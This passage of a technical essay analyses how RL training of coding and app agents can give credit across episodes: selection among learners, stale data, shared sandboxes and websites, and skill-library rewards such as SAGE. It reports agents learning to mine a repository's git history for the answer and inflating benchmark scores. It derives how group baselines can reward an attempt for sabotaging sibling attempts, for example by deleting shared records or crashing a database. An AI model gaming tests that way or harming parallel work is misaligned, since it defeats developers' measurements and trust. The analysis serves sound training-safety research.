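| Cooperates after defecting, −1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Defects after cooperating, +1/2 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Defects after defecting, −1/2 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

Within each policy's data, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating (0.4 against −0.1 for the first policy, and −0.4 against −0.9 for the second). The order reverses in the pooled data, an example of Simpson's paradox. Cooperating averages −0.18 and defecting −0.32, because most of the cooperations come from the environment with good start states and most of the defections come from the other.

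If the current policy cooperates half the time and training treats these 200 moves as that policy's own, the average update favours cooperation. With fresh data, it would favour defection about three and a half times as strongly. Using the batch's average reward as the baseline doesn't fix this, although it was enough to correct the error with data from the single old policy that cooperated 90% of the time. The pooled data contain as many cooperations as defections, just as fresh data would, so the error comes entirely from which start states are paired with which action.

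Importance weights, the correction for old data mentioned earlier, remove this error. The current policy cooperates half the time, so a cooperation by the first policy, which cooperates 90% of the time, gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a defection gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. After weighting, each policy's moves count as 50 cooperations and 50 defections. For the first policy, 90% of each follow a cooperation, and for the second, 10% do. In the weighted pool, half of the cooperations and half of the defections therefore have a good start, and cooperating averages −1/2 and defecting 0, as with fresh data. The weights remove the link between the start state and the action without changing how common each start state is, so good starts raise both averages equally.

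A developer has to compute each weight from the probabilities of the policy that made that move. If the developer treated the batch as coming from one average policy, every weight would be 1 and the weighting would have no effect, because the two old policies together cooperate exactly half the time. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training agents on data from several versions of a model, therefore stores each token's original probability with the rollout.

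Limiting the weights brings some of the error back. If training caps them at 2, the update still favours defection, but at only 22% of the strength it should have. Dropping every move with a weight of 4 or more is worse in this example, because it removes each old policy's less common move. Only the first policy's cooperations and the second policy's defections remain, so the update favours cooperation again. These figures assume a single baseline for the whole batch. Using each environment's own average as its baseline would make the update favour defection even without weights, though less strongly than it should.

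### How stale the data are in practice

Developers do train on mixtures of policies. Agent rollouts vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest leaves expensive processors idle. Many systems therefore train asynchronously, updating the model while rollouts are still running. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a training step took about 97 seconds when the system waited for every rollout and about 26 seconds when it didn't. *GLM-5* (2026) describes fully asynchronous training of a large released model on coding and search tasks.

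The usual measure of staleness is policy lag, the number of updates between the version that produced a rollout and the version that learns from it. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents with an average lag of 3.1 updates, and cut it to 2.0 by spreading rollouts more evenly across the six copies of the model that generated them. It dropped rollouts more than four versions old and capped the weights at 2. A single rollout could span several versions, because the system loaded new versions while the agent was still working. *Laminar* (2025), a training system with no fixed limit on staleness, reports that the lag usually stayed under 3. Li and colleagues tested limits of up to 8 updates on mathematics problems and found that early learning slowed as the limit rose, most clearly at 8.

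Developers also limit the corrections in ways that matter in the two-policy example. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method used to train GLM-5.2. In their coding runs, they ignored every token with a weight outside the range 0.2 to 4, accepting "a controlled degree of off-policy bias" in exchange for simpler computation. Their method uses a critic instead of one average baseline, so it would already remove any luck the critic can predict from the start state.

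Policies two or three updates apart differ far less than policies that cooperate 90% and 10% of the time. If two policies are equally represented and their cooperation rates are equally far above and below 50%, the pooled data favour cooperation only if one rate is above about 85% and the other below about 15%. In the earlier example of a shared repository, where cleaning up loses 2 points now and gains 10 points for the next rollout, the rates would have to be about 72% and 28%. If two versions clean up 51% and 49% of the time, the correlation can outweigh an immediate loss only when that loss is below 0.04% of the later benefit. The effect is therefore probably negligible in ordinary asynchronous training unless the action gives up almost no immediate reward. Larger gaps are possible when developers reuse rollouts from much earlier in training or from different models.

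### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, "hidden" if it would not, and "pursued" if the learner actually shows the behaviour. The game's incentive to cooperate is always present, but plain REINFORCE hides it. Population-based training can reveal it. Q-learning with the special initialization can too, but only 10 of the 30 agents pursued it.

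A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, the training is too short, or the run is unlucky. Krueger and colleagues chose very simple games for this reason, expecting a learner to pursue any revealed incentive. It is much less safe to expect this of a coding agent. If the agent leaves no useful notes after a short training run, the training may have hidden the incentive, or the agent may not have had enough practice to learn that notes help.

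They also built a simulation of news recommendation, with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked the top article. Adding selection among 20 learners, scored on how accurately they predicted clicks, made accuracy rise faster and the users change faster. At accuracies below 60%, the learners under selection changed their users less than ordinary learners did, and only the more accurate ones changed them more. This suggests that a learner may need some skill before it can exploit a revealed incentive.

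### Rotating learners through environments

Context swapping is the proposed remedy. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the start state of the next learner to arrive. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's own score and raises a competitor's.

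In both test games, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level without selection. It also worked for Q-learning, where no agent came to cooperate most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every move, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this exception. Chance may play a part, because copies of one learner can take over such a small group within a few moves, before REINFORCE has taught that learner to defect.

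Context swapping failed in the news simulation. With selection, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in the next. Code repositories would diverge too. Swapping also can't help when a single model produces all the rollouts, since each agent has the same weights as the one before it. A reset before the scored move would remove cooperators' advantage in Krueger's game more directly, since a defector earns 1/2 more than a cooperator from the same start state.

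### How much selection adds to gradient descent

Carlsmith gives an example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This favours agents that gave up reward in earlier games to do better in the last one. But he thinks choosing between agents in this way "may exert a much weaker degree of selection pressure" than gradient descent, depending on the details. He thinks looser forms of selection, such as researchers trying several algorithms and keeping the one that works best, are generally weak enough to ignore when judging how likely a model is to scheme.

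Selection conveys little information, which supports his view. Choosing one agent out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits, and choosing one out of eight conveys 3, whereas a gradient update can adjust every trainable weight using every rollout in the batch. Selection also can't favour a habit that none of the models has. Krueger's game suits selection unusually well because it has one adjustable number, up to 1,000 learners and as few as one move between selections.

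Language-model populations are much smaller. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method has seen little use in post-training. The study ran eight learners at a time on puzzles, general reasoning tasks and two sets of app-based agent tasks. Only learners in the bottom quarter could be replaced, and only if they lagged far enough behind the best. Selection still had a large effect when some learners were failing. On the puzzles, with badly chosen settings, independent learners averaged 41% on the test, while learners that could copy each other's weights averaged 70%, without any random changes to their settings. With well-chosen settings, the gain was only about 2 points, from 75% to 78%.

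Whether such selection rewards carryover depends on where the developers measure the scores. For Gaia2, a set of personal-assistant tasks, Xu and colleagues used different simulated users for training and validation, with separate emails, calendars and files. Even if changes to a training calendar persisted, they could raise a validation score only by changing what the model learned from later training tasks.

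If the developers instead scored each learner in the environment it had been changing, selection could favour useful carryover, but noise in the scores could hide the benefit. AppWorld, the other set of app tasks, had 55 validation tasks. With one attempt at each and success rates near 50%, the difference between two learners' scores has a standard error of about 9.5 points. In the repository example, an agent that always cleans up has a long-run pass rate 8 points higher than one that never does, so a single comparison could easily favour the wrong agent.

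## A repository shared by several attempts at the same task

A developer who starts eight attempts at one task usually wants them to be independent, but if they share a disk, a database, an account or a website, one attempt can change what the others find. In Krueger's game, a plain policy gradient did not account for an action's effect on other rollouts. With a group baseline, that effect changes the update, and an action can become more likely because it harmed the other attempts.

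### Separate sandboxes

Most systems prevent accidental sharing by giving each attempt its own container. Liu and colleagues ran up to 252 containers at once on the same machine that trained their coding agents. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, also uses one sandbox per attempt. Its task images lack some tools, including the agent program and the grading software. To avoid the time needed to install them for every attempt, the system mounts them read-only, so an agent can run the tools but can't alter them for other attempts.

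Web agents also need separate browsers. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each rollout its own browser session so that cookies wouldn't leak between them. Its agent writes notes to a "persistent" memory bank, but the bank starts empty in every rollout, so no notes carry over.

Belayer, the crash-recovery system built by Zhou and colleagues, can copy an environment partway through a task. Between two of the agent's actions, it pauses every process in the container, archives the files changed since the start, and saves the processes' state. It treats a snapshot as usable only when both the file archive and the process state are complete. To restore a snapshot, it creates a new container from the original image, puts the changed files back, and restarts the processes from their saved state.

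Restarting a rollout would waste a lot of work, since the median rollout took about 461 seconds. But Belayer relies on the sandboxes already being isolated, so it couldn't undo their writes to a shared remote database.

An agent may not recognise interference. In one test, Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error into a rollout. The model treated the error as part of the task and changed its next action, and the real bug stayed hidden. A fault caused by another attempt could mislead a model in the same way.

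Separate containers on one machine also compete for its processors. Liu and colleagues' scheduler set aside a quarter of a processor core for each container, but a container could use up to four cores if they were free. Commands timed out after 60 seconds, so in principle one attempt's heavy build could slow another's tests enough to make them fail. The system held back new containers when processor or memory use got too high, which should make this rare. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's platform puts up to 3,200 containers on one machine. Several containers can share a graphics processor for light work, but a container can have one to itself for tasks that measure speed.

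Accidental sharing happens in practice. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports race conditions between agents over shared file paths, counters and graders, and says developers merged fixes for such problems in 24 repositories of training environments. The project trains agents on collective rewards, so some of the agents involved may have been partners in one rollout rather than separate attempts. The developers first noticed many of the faults in their environments by examining rollouts, not by reviewing code.

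### Websites that keep earlier changes

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and several other websites. Some tasks only involve finding information, but in others the agent must submit or post something, and the site keeps the change. Under WebArena's instructions, users reset the sites after running all 812 tasks, so during a single pass the agent can encounter changes made in earlier tasks. Nobody updates the model during this evaluation, so the interference can only distort scores.

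Researchers have also trained agents on these sites. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports that they managed to keep only four servers running, which allowed at most four sessions at a time. The agent went through the tasks in order, and the researchers restarted the servers and reset the sites after each full sweep to avoid interference between tasks. This only prevents one sweep from affecting the next. With 647 training tasks and four servers, a change made early in a sweep could still be there more than a hundred rollouts later.

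*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) discusses the problem for group baselines. The project used GRPO, with groups of eight rollouts, to train a model that warns a web agent about likely mistakes. In the official set-up, all tasks on a site share one copy of the site, so simultaneous attempts at a task would contaminate one another. The researchers cite this as a reason for creating isolated copies of the four sites where tasks make changes, but they didn't measure how large the effect would have been. They left only the map site in its official form.

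Isolating the attempts from each other was expensive. The official reset takes minutes, which is too slow for training, so the researchers switched to a lighter kind of container. Requests still timed out often, and training cost roughly twice as much as in a text-based science game they also used, so they left out some comparison runs. Teams with smaller budgets have an obvious motive to share sites and hope that the attempts don't interfere much.

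### Answers already in the repository

A fresh container removes what earlier attempts left behind, but it also restores everything in the image, including the developers' mistakes. SWE-bench and similar collections build each task from a real repository as it was just before someone fixed a bug. Many of the images also contained the repository's later history, including the fix, which an agent could find with one ordinary git command and no internet access.

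This loophole comes from information left in the start state, not from carryover between rollouts. Every attempt gets the same copy of the fix whatever the others do, and reward from an agent's own episode is enough to teach it to use that fix. In a training run that Liu and colleagues carried out without removing the history, 39% of rollouts used a git command that reached past the starting version. The share rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, and using such commands raised average reward by 0.30.

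The same loophole inflates evaluation scores. When *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed the later history from SWE-bench Pro, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on 300 tasks in other programming languages. None scored higher without that history, and Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues point out that evaluators can correct an inflated score by tightening the test, but a model that has learned to look up answers needs retraining.

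Developers now commonly remove the repository's later history before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) keeps the history only up to the starting version and cuts the containers off from the network. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) cleans the history and isolates each task from the resources of other tasks. Such cleanups can fail unnoticed. Liu and colleagues discovered 240 steps into an earlier run that their cleanup hadn't happened. They now check that no references to other versions remain after the cleanup.

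If several attempts shared one repository, the loophole could cause carryover between them. An agent that committed its repair would leave an answer for the next attempt where agents have already learned to look.

### How a group baseline scores effects on other attempts

Suppose that an action in one of G attempts at a task changes that attempt's own reward by a, and changes the average reward of the other G − 1 attempts by b. The group average, which GRPO subtracts from each reward, then changes by (a + (G − 1)b)/G. The change in the attempt's advantage is

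$$
\Delta A = a - \frac{a + (G-1)\,b}{G} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)(a - b)
$$

This result is derived from the formula rather than observed in a training run, and for now it omits the division by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose eight attempts share a test database and each has a 50% chance of passing. One attempt deletes some records that it no longer needs. Its own chance stays at 50%, but each of the other seven now has a 30% chance. The expected group average drops from 0.5 to (0.5 + 7 × 0.3)/8, or 0.325. The expected advantage of the attempt that deleted the records rises from 0 to 0.175, so training makes the deletion more likely, even though it reduces the group's expected number of passes by 1.4. If that attempt had instead repaired a fault in the database and raised the other chances to 70%, its expected advantage would have been −0.175.

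| Action in one of eight attempts | Own pass chance | Each other attempt's pass chance | Change in advantage | Change in expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms only the others | 0 | −0.2 | +0.175 | −1.4 |
| Helps only the others | 0 | +0.2 | −0.175 | +1.4 |
| Helps only itself | +0.2 | 0 | +0.175 | +0.2 |
| Helps all equally | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Harms all, itself less | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.0875 | −1.5 |

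Training reinforces an action that lowers each of the seven other attempts' chances of success as strongly as one that raises the attempt's own chances by the same amount. A fix that helps all the attempts equally is not reinforced, and an action that harms all of them still becomes more likely if it harms the others more than the attempt that took it.

The deletion also lowers the rewards of the other seven attempts. If it lowers them by the same amount whatever those attempts do, its effect on their updates averages out to zero, as in Krueger's game. Reinforcement for deleting comes only from the attempt that did it.

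In that game, training neither encouraged nor discouraged an action that helped later rollouts without lowering the immediate reward. Here, training discourages such an action because it affects the baseline that its own reward is compared with, which breaks the third condition for the cancellation.

Attempts can face the same random events without causing this problem. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) compares groups whose attempts all face the same schedule of random events, such as failing tool calls, with groups whose attempts each get their own schedule. An attempt can't change the schedule the others face, so b is zero in both designs.

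### How strong the pressure could be

The history loophole offers a rough comparison for the deletion's 0.175. If reading the history raised an attempt's own reward by 0.30 and didn't change the others' rewards, it added about 0.26 to that attempt's advantage in a group of eight. With that incentive, reading the history went from about 5% of rollouts to 99% in 190 training steps. The deletion's figure is two-thirds of 0.26, so it is large enough to matter.

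However, an agent has to try an action before training can reinforce it. Coding agents often look at a repository's history anyway, but few ordinary actions would lower seven other attempts' chances of success by 20 percentage points each. An action that does this to only one of the seven adds just 0.025. In most systems, accidental interference probably has an effect closer to this smaller one, which noise in the rewards could easily hide.

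The incentive is larger for an attempt that is unlikely to pass. Suppose a command crashes the shared database and every attempt fails. For an attempt with a 50% chance of passing, a and b are both −0.5, so the crash brings no gain. But an agent that has made no progress after 90 commands may have almost no chance left. Its expected advantage is about −0.44 if the other seven attempts continue normally, and 0 if all eight fail. The crash lets it avoid a penalty, though not earn a positive advantage, and training makes the alternatives to crashing less likely. This effect is limited because many of the other attempts may have finished by the time an agent is hopelessly stuck.

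Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as Savadikar and colleagues do, can increase the advantage of being the only attempt that passes. If four of eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 0.5, which becomes 1 after the division. If one of the four makes the other three fail, its advantage rises to 0.875, which becomes about 2.65 after the division. Liu and colleagues chose not to divide, so the same interference in their system would raise the advantage only from 0.5 to 0.875.

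### Attempts that run one after another

The effect shrinks if the attempts run in sequence, because an action can't change the reward of an attempt that has already finished. Suppose again that an action lowers each later attempt's chance of success by 0.2 and doesn't affect the attempt that takes it. In a group of eight, the first attempt gains 0.175 in advantage, the fourth gains 0.1, and the last gains nothing. The average gain is 0.0875, half of what it is when every attempt can affect all the others. If the action affects only the next attempt, the first seven gain 0.025 each.

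This is a form of cross-episode credit, but it has the opposite effect to the rule that pushed Carlsmith's agent towards giving. With eight attempts, the group baseline subtracts an eighth of each later attempt's reward from the earlier attempt's advantage. The incentivized episode therefore extends to the end of the group, but training favours earlier attempts that lower the rewards of later ones.

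Sharing an environment can also reduce the credit an attempt gets for completing the task and give credit to attempts that do nothing. Suppose the task is to post a reply on a forum, and eight attempts use the same forum in turn. The grader checks only whether the reply is there. The first two attempts fail, the third posts the reply, and the last five pass without doing anything. With six passes out of eight, the baseline is 0.75, so the third attempt and the five idle ones each get an advantage of 0.25. If each attempt had had its own forum, the third would have got 0.875 and the idle ones −0.125 each.

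If an action affects only rollouts outside the group, b is zero, and training doesn't push the agent to harm or help those rollouts. An agent that damages the online shop for a different task an hour later gains nothing from the damage. In a sweep that visits each task once before a reset, any interference within the sweep affects only other tasks. Those tasks may become harder or easier, but the agent wouldn't be rewarded for that if the baseline comes from attempts at the same task.

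The relevant group is the set of rollouts whose rewards enter the baseline, which need not be attempts at the same task. If a developer subtracts the average reward of a whole batch of 128 rollouts, a rollout's advantage rises when any of the other 127 receives a lower reward. An action that lowers seven of those rewards by 0.2 each would raise the advantage by about 0.011, one-sixteenth of the increase in a group of eight.

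### Remedies and their gaps

Fresh containers leave remote services and host directories shared, and the attempts still compete for processor time.

Grading in a clean environment adds some protection. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes an evaluator that applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs its own tests there, so altered tests, leftover processes and extra packages in the agent's workspace can't change the result. But if the agent copied another attempt's repair from a shared disk, the patch will still pass.

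When developers can't copy a whole service, they can at least give each attempt its own account. This separates mailboxes, shopping baskets and private files, but the attempts still share anything common to all users, such as public posts, stock levels, search results and a limit on total requests. In the forum example, eight accounts would all see the same reply.

Developers can also leave the environment shared and take the baseline from something the action can't affect, such as attempts on another server, earlier attempts at the same task, or a critic's estimate made from the start state. An action then changes the advantage only by a, its effect on its own attempt, so harming other attempts no longer raises the advantage and helping them no longer lowers it. Leaving an attempt's own reward out of the group average, as some methods do, isn't enough, because the advantage then changes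 by a − b, and the deletion raises it by 0.2 instead of 0.175.

This remedy stops rewarding an agent for harming other attempts, but it doesn't penalize the harm. An agent that speeds up its own tests by clearing a shared cache would still get credit for the speed and no penalty for slowing the others. The comparison also becomes noisier. If one attempt breaks the database, every later attempt that uses it scores poorly against a baseline from a server where the database still works. This noise is random and cancels on average, but the model may need many more rollouts to learn the same thing.

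Liu and colleagues' cleanup failure went unnoticed, which is a reason to test isolation directly. Before a group starts, a program can check that all eight start states match, then write a harmless marker file or record from one sandbox and look for it in the other seven. This test would reveal a shared disk or database but not competition for processors, which developers would have to look for in the timing of the rollouts.

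## Two app tasks in a row with a shared skill library

Some developers create carryover on purpose and reward an agent for using it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a method called SAGE to train an agent on pairs of similar tasks, letting it reuse functions it wrote in the first task during the second. They also tried three rules for assigning credit in the same environment, so the rules can be compared directly.

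### An agent that writes its own functions

The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps (among them Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo) with more than 100 simulated users. The agent writes Python code that can call any of the apps' 457 functions. AppWorld's 750 tasks form 250 scenarios, each containing three tasks with similar instructions but different users. In one scenario, the first task is to text any of the user's parents and siblings who don't have a Venmo account, and the second is to do the same for another user's siblings and roommates. When the agent finishes, a program checks the state of the apps and returns a reward between 0 and 1, where 1 means the task is complete.

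To log in to Spotify, SAGE's agent defines a general login function, calls it, and revises it if it fails, whereas an ordinary agent would call the app directly. Functions that run without error go into a skill library. In the Venmo scenario, the trained agent read the apps' documentation during the first task and wrote five functions, including one to find contacts by relationship and one to check who had an account. In the second task, it called all five and didn't consult the documentation.

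In several earlier systems, the agent wrote up its skills only after finishing a task. Wang and colleagues merged the two stages, partly to keep the agent's context short. With the stages merged, a function that helps the agent finish the first task can earn reward in its own episode, so training may reinforce writing functions even if the second task's outcome isn't counted. In the earlier example, by contrast, cleaning up a repository was only a drawback for the current rollout.

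The base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, used the library poorly when given only instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate 1,129 successful examples from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept examples only from scenarios in which at least the first two tasks had succeeded, because a failure in the second usually pointed to faulty functions from the first. This filter therefore favoured first-task actions for their effects on a later rollout, before reinforcement learning began.

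### How the first task earns credit for the second

Each training step covers 24 scenarios. The system draws two tasks from each scenario and runs the pair eight times, which gives 384 rollouts. Each run of a pair, called a chain, starts with an empty library, and functions from the first task are available in the second. Chains don't share libraries, so they can't interfere with each other as attempts on a shared server can.

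Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards that the checking program gives the two tasks, and let $u$ be 1 if the second task uses a function written in the first, and 0 otherwise. SAGE then credits the tasks with

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= r_1 + \mathbf{1}[r_1=1]\;\mathbf{1}[r_2=1]\;u \\
R_2 &= r_2 + \mathbf{1}[r_2=1]\;u
\end{aligned}
$$

where each bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. (A rollout that stops without writing any code gets a penalty of 1.) The cross-episode credit comes from $\mathbf{1}[r_2=1]\,u$ in the first line. The first task earns an extra point if the second succeeds with one of its functions. The incentivized episode for actions in the first task therefore includes the second task, although each task is a separate rollout with its own score.

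The first task must also succeed to earn the bonus. If it fails but leaves a login function that the second task uses successfully, the second task gets 2 points and the first gets none. The rule therefore gives a weaker incentive to help the next task than adding that task's reward would. In the repository example, cleaning up lowered the current task's chance of success from 50% to 48% and raised the next task's from 50% to 60%. Suppose every success in the second task uses the cleanup or something else the first task left. Under SAGE's rule, the first task's expected credit rises from 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 without the cleanup to 0.48 × 1.6 = 0.768 with it. This is a gain of 0.018, compared with a gain of 0.08 if training added all of the next task's reward and a loss of 0.02 under own-episode reward.

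Training compares each task only with the tasks in the same position in the other seven chains, so a first task that helps the second doesn't raise its own baseline.

In each of the eight runs, the second task starts with a different library, so some runs have an advantage. As in Krueger's game, this luck cancels out on average because each batch of rollouts is used for only one update, which keeps the data fresh.

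### Results under three crediting rules

SAGE's standard rule is the skill bonus. The two alternatives keep the chains and the library but change the bonus. Under the own-outcome rule, each task gets only its own reward, so $R_1 = r_1$ and $R_2 = r_2$. Under the chain bonus, both tasks get an extra point if both succeed, whether or not the second uses a function from the first.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained agents on 168 new tasks from 56 scenarios. A scenario counts as complete only if all three tasks succeed. During these tests, the agents that had trained with a skill library built one up over each scenario's three tasks.

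| Training | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2 ± 2.7 | 51.8 ± 5.8 | 16.4 |
| GRPO after imitating Claude, no library | 66.1 ± 1.3 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Library, own outcome | 69.8 ± 1.0 | 55.4 ± 1.4 | 13.1 |
| Library, chain bonus | 67.9 ± 2.1 | 56.6 ± 1.6 | 15.7 |
| Library, skill bonus | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 |

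The own-outcome agent did better than the agent in the second row, which had also imitated Claude but had no library. So carryover can be useful even when reinforcement learning gives the first task no credit for it, perhaps because the agent already tended to write reusable functions and those functions helped with the task it was working on.

The skill bonus raised completed scenarios by another 5.3 points, from 31 of 56 to 34. The error margins in the table come from three test runs of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if Wang and colleagues repeated the training. That variation could easily be larger than three scenarios.

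Wang and colleagues also tested the skill-bonus agent with an empty library for every task. It completed 71.4% of tasks and 54.8% of scenarios, so the library added about one task out of 168 but about three scenarios out of 56. The two gains can differ because the library makes the tasks in a scenario more likely to succeed or fail together. For example, good functions might raise one scenario from two successes to three, while bad functions make a task fail in another scenario that was already failing. The scenario score then rises and the task score stays the same. Scenario completion is therefore sensitive to carryover but exaggerates how much more work the agent gets done.

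With the library, the same agent needed 12.1 steps per task instead of 16.0. But the library probably doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues found that SAGE generated 59% less text than ordinary GRPO, because an agent trained with GRPO after imitating Claude generated even less than SAGE without a library (1,284 tokens per task against 1,475).

The skill-bonus agent wrote more functions than the agents trained under the other two rules and used them more often. When an agent did use a function, its success rate was similar under all three rules, so the bonus seems to have changed how often the agent used its functions more than how well it used them. The chain-bonus agent used its functions even less than the own-outcome agent did, although its reward for the first task also included credit for success in the second.

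### Four chains under each rule

A group of four chains shows how the rules differ. The last three columns give the advantages for the first task, with failure counted as a reward of 0.

| Chain | First task succeeds | Second task succeeds | Second uses a function from the first | Own outcome | Chain bonus | Skill bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | +0.25 | +0.75 | +1 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | +0.25 | +0.75 | 0 |
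| C | Yes | No | Yes | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | No | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1 |

Under the own-outcome rule, the first tasks of A, B and C get the same advantage because they all succeeded. The chain bonus lowers C's advantage because its second task failed, but it treats A and B the same, reinforcing everything the agent did in their first tasks three times as strongly as the own-outcome rule does. Although B's functions went unused, only the skill bonus gives its first task a lower advantage than A's.

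Wang and colleagues suggest that the chain bonus led to less skill use because many chains succeed early in training without the library. The bonus then reinforces whatever the agent did in those chains, including ignoring the library's functions.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy gradient doesn't reinforce a behaviour merely because it is common. If the second task succeeds equally often with and without a saved function, the chain bonus is equally likely either way and has no average effect on whether the model uses one. The bonus discourages skill use on average only if using a function makes success less likely. Suppose the second task succeeds 50% of the time with a saved function and 55% without one. Under the own-outcome rule, using a function then lowers expected reward by 0.05. After a successful first task, the chain bonus doubles the value of success, so the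 reduction becomes 0.10.

Before any training, using the library seemed to hurt the model, which completed 30.7% of tasks with it and 34.7% without it. But reinforcement learning started after the model had learned to imitate Claude, when it completed 55.2% with the library and 54.8% without it, so on average there was little or no pressure against using the library at that point. The low skill use under the chain bonus may come from some kinds of task where the functions still hurt performance, or from chance in a single training run.

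With the same success rates of 50% and 55%, the skill bonus raises the second task's expected reward to 1.0 when the agent uses a function, compared with 0.55 when it doesn't. The agent gains from using functions as long as the second task succeeds more than half as often with them as without them. The four chains are exactly at that limit, since the second task succeeds in one of the two chains that use a function and in both of those that don't. Its advantages under the skill bonus are +1, 0, −1 and 0, which average zero for both choices.

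The skill bonus can therefore train an agent to use functions that make it less likely to succeed. The bonus is also the same for a trivial function as for one that completes most of the task. The instructions tell the agent to save only functions with several steps and to use them only where they fit, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does either.

### The cross-task term was never tested alone

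The skill bonus gives the first task credit for what happens in the second, and it also rewards the second task for using the library. The second task's bonus is own-episode reward, since it rewards an action in the same rollout, and it would encourage skill use even if the first task got nothing extra. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues would have needed one version that gave the bonus only to the first task and another that gave it only to the second.

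The chain bonus also rewards the first task when the second succeeds, yet scenario completion was only 1.2 points higher with it than with the own-outcome rule, and task completion was 1.9 points lower. This makes it doubtful that cross-episode credit alone produced the improvement.

Training on longer chains didn't help either. In a version with three tasks, the agent could earn a bonus on the first task for succeeding at either of the later two, but only once. On the middle task, it could earn one bonus for writing functions and another for using them. The agent completed 54.8% of scenarios, compared with 60.7% after training on pairs, even though the test also has three tasks in a row. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agent writes most of the useful functions during the first task, so most of the bonuses for writing go to that task, and the libraries differ more between chains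 by the third task, which makes the comparisons noisier.

Wang and colleagues also chose the final model in a way that favoured helping with later tasks. They saved the model every five steps and kept the version from step 75, which had the highest combined task and scenario scores on AppWorld's development tasks. A version whose early functions help with later tasks will tend to complete more scenarios, so this is a mild form of outer selection for useful carryover. If they chose the own-outcome model the same way, it too was selected partly for helping with later tasks, in addition to the filter on Claude's examples.

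All these results come from one model and one benchmark, and they depend on the examples from Claude. Without those examples, the best version of SAGE completed 68.3% of tasks and 55.3% of scenarios, which is close to ordinary GRPO given the margins of error. The main tests also used AppWorld's labels to show the agent only functions from the same scenario. When the agent had to search the whole library for relevant functions, it completed 56.0% of scenarios.

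### Training the writing of skills separately

Several systems from 2026 separate writing skills from using them, which makes it easier to see what credit from later tasks does. *Evolving-RL* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in both roles. After attempting a task, the model writes several sets of advice based on that attempt. It then tries the original task and several similar ones with each set. The reward for writing a set is the average success of the attempts that use it, while each attempt gets credit only for its own result. All the sets come from the same attempt and are tested on the same tasks, so comparing them is fairer than comparing chains in SAGE, where each chain begins with its own attempt at the first task.

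The table compares training one role with training both, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Scores are the percentage of tasks completed. New task types are those that did not appear in training.

| Role trained | Familiar types, with own advice | Familiar types, without advice | New types, with own advice | New types, without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
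| Neither | 50.9 | 51.9 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Writing advice | 73.7 | 62.6 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| Solving tasks | 97.8 | 98.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Both | 98.6 | 97.4 | 88.6 | 81.1 |

Training the model only to write advice nearly isolates cross-task credit, because the original task is only one of the tasks that determine the reward. The model learned to write advice that helped with familiar types of task but not with new ones. When trained only to solve tasks, the model did no better with its own advice than without it. Fan and colleagues think it learned to ignore advice that was often poor. After training in both roles, advice raised success on new types of task by 7.5 points.

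This is stronger evidence for cross-episode credit than the SAGE comparison, because the solving role never gets a bonus just for using advice. The test still isn't perfectly controlled, because the solving-only model practised with a fixed skill library and so learned from different advice than the model trained in both roles.

*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to SAGE's design. A 4-billion-parameter model works through three related tasks and rewrites a document of advice after each of the first two. Solving a task gets credit only for that task's reward, while rewriting the document gets credit only for the rewards of later tasks, with nearer tasks counting for more. Each rewrite comes too late to affect the score of the task just finished, so under own-episode reward it would get no credit.

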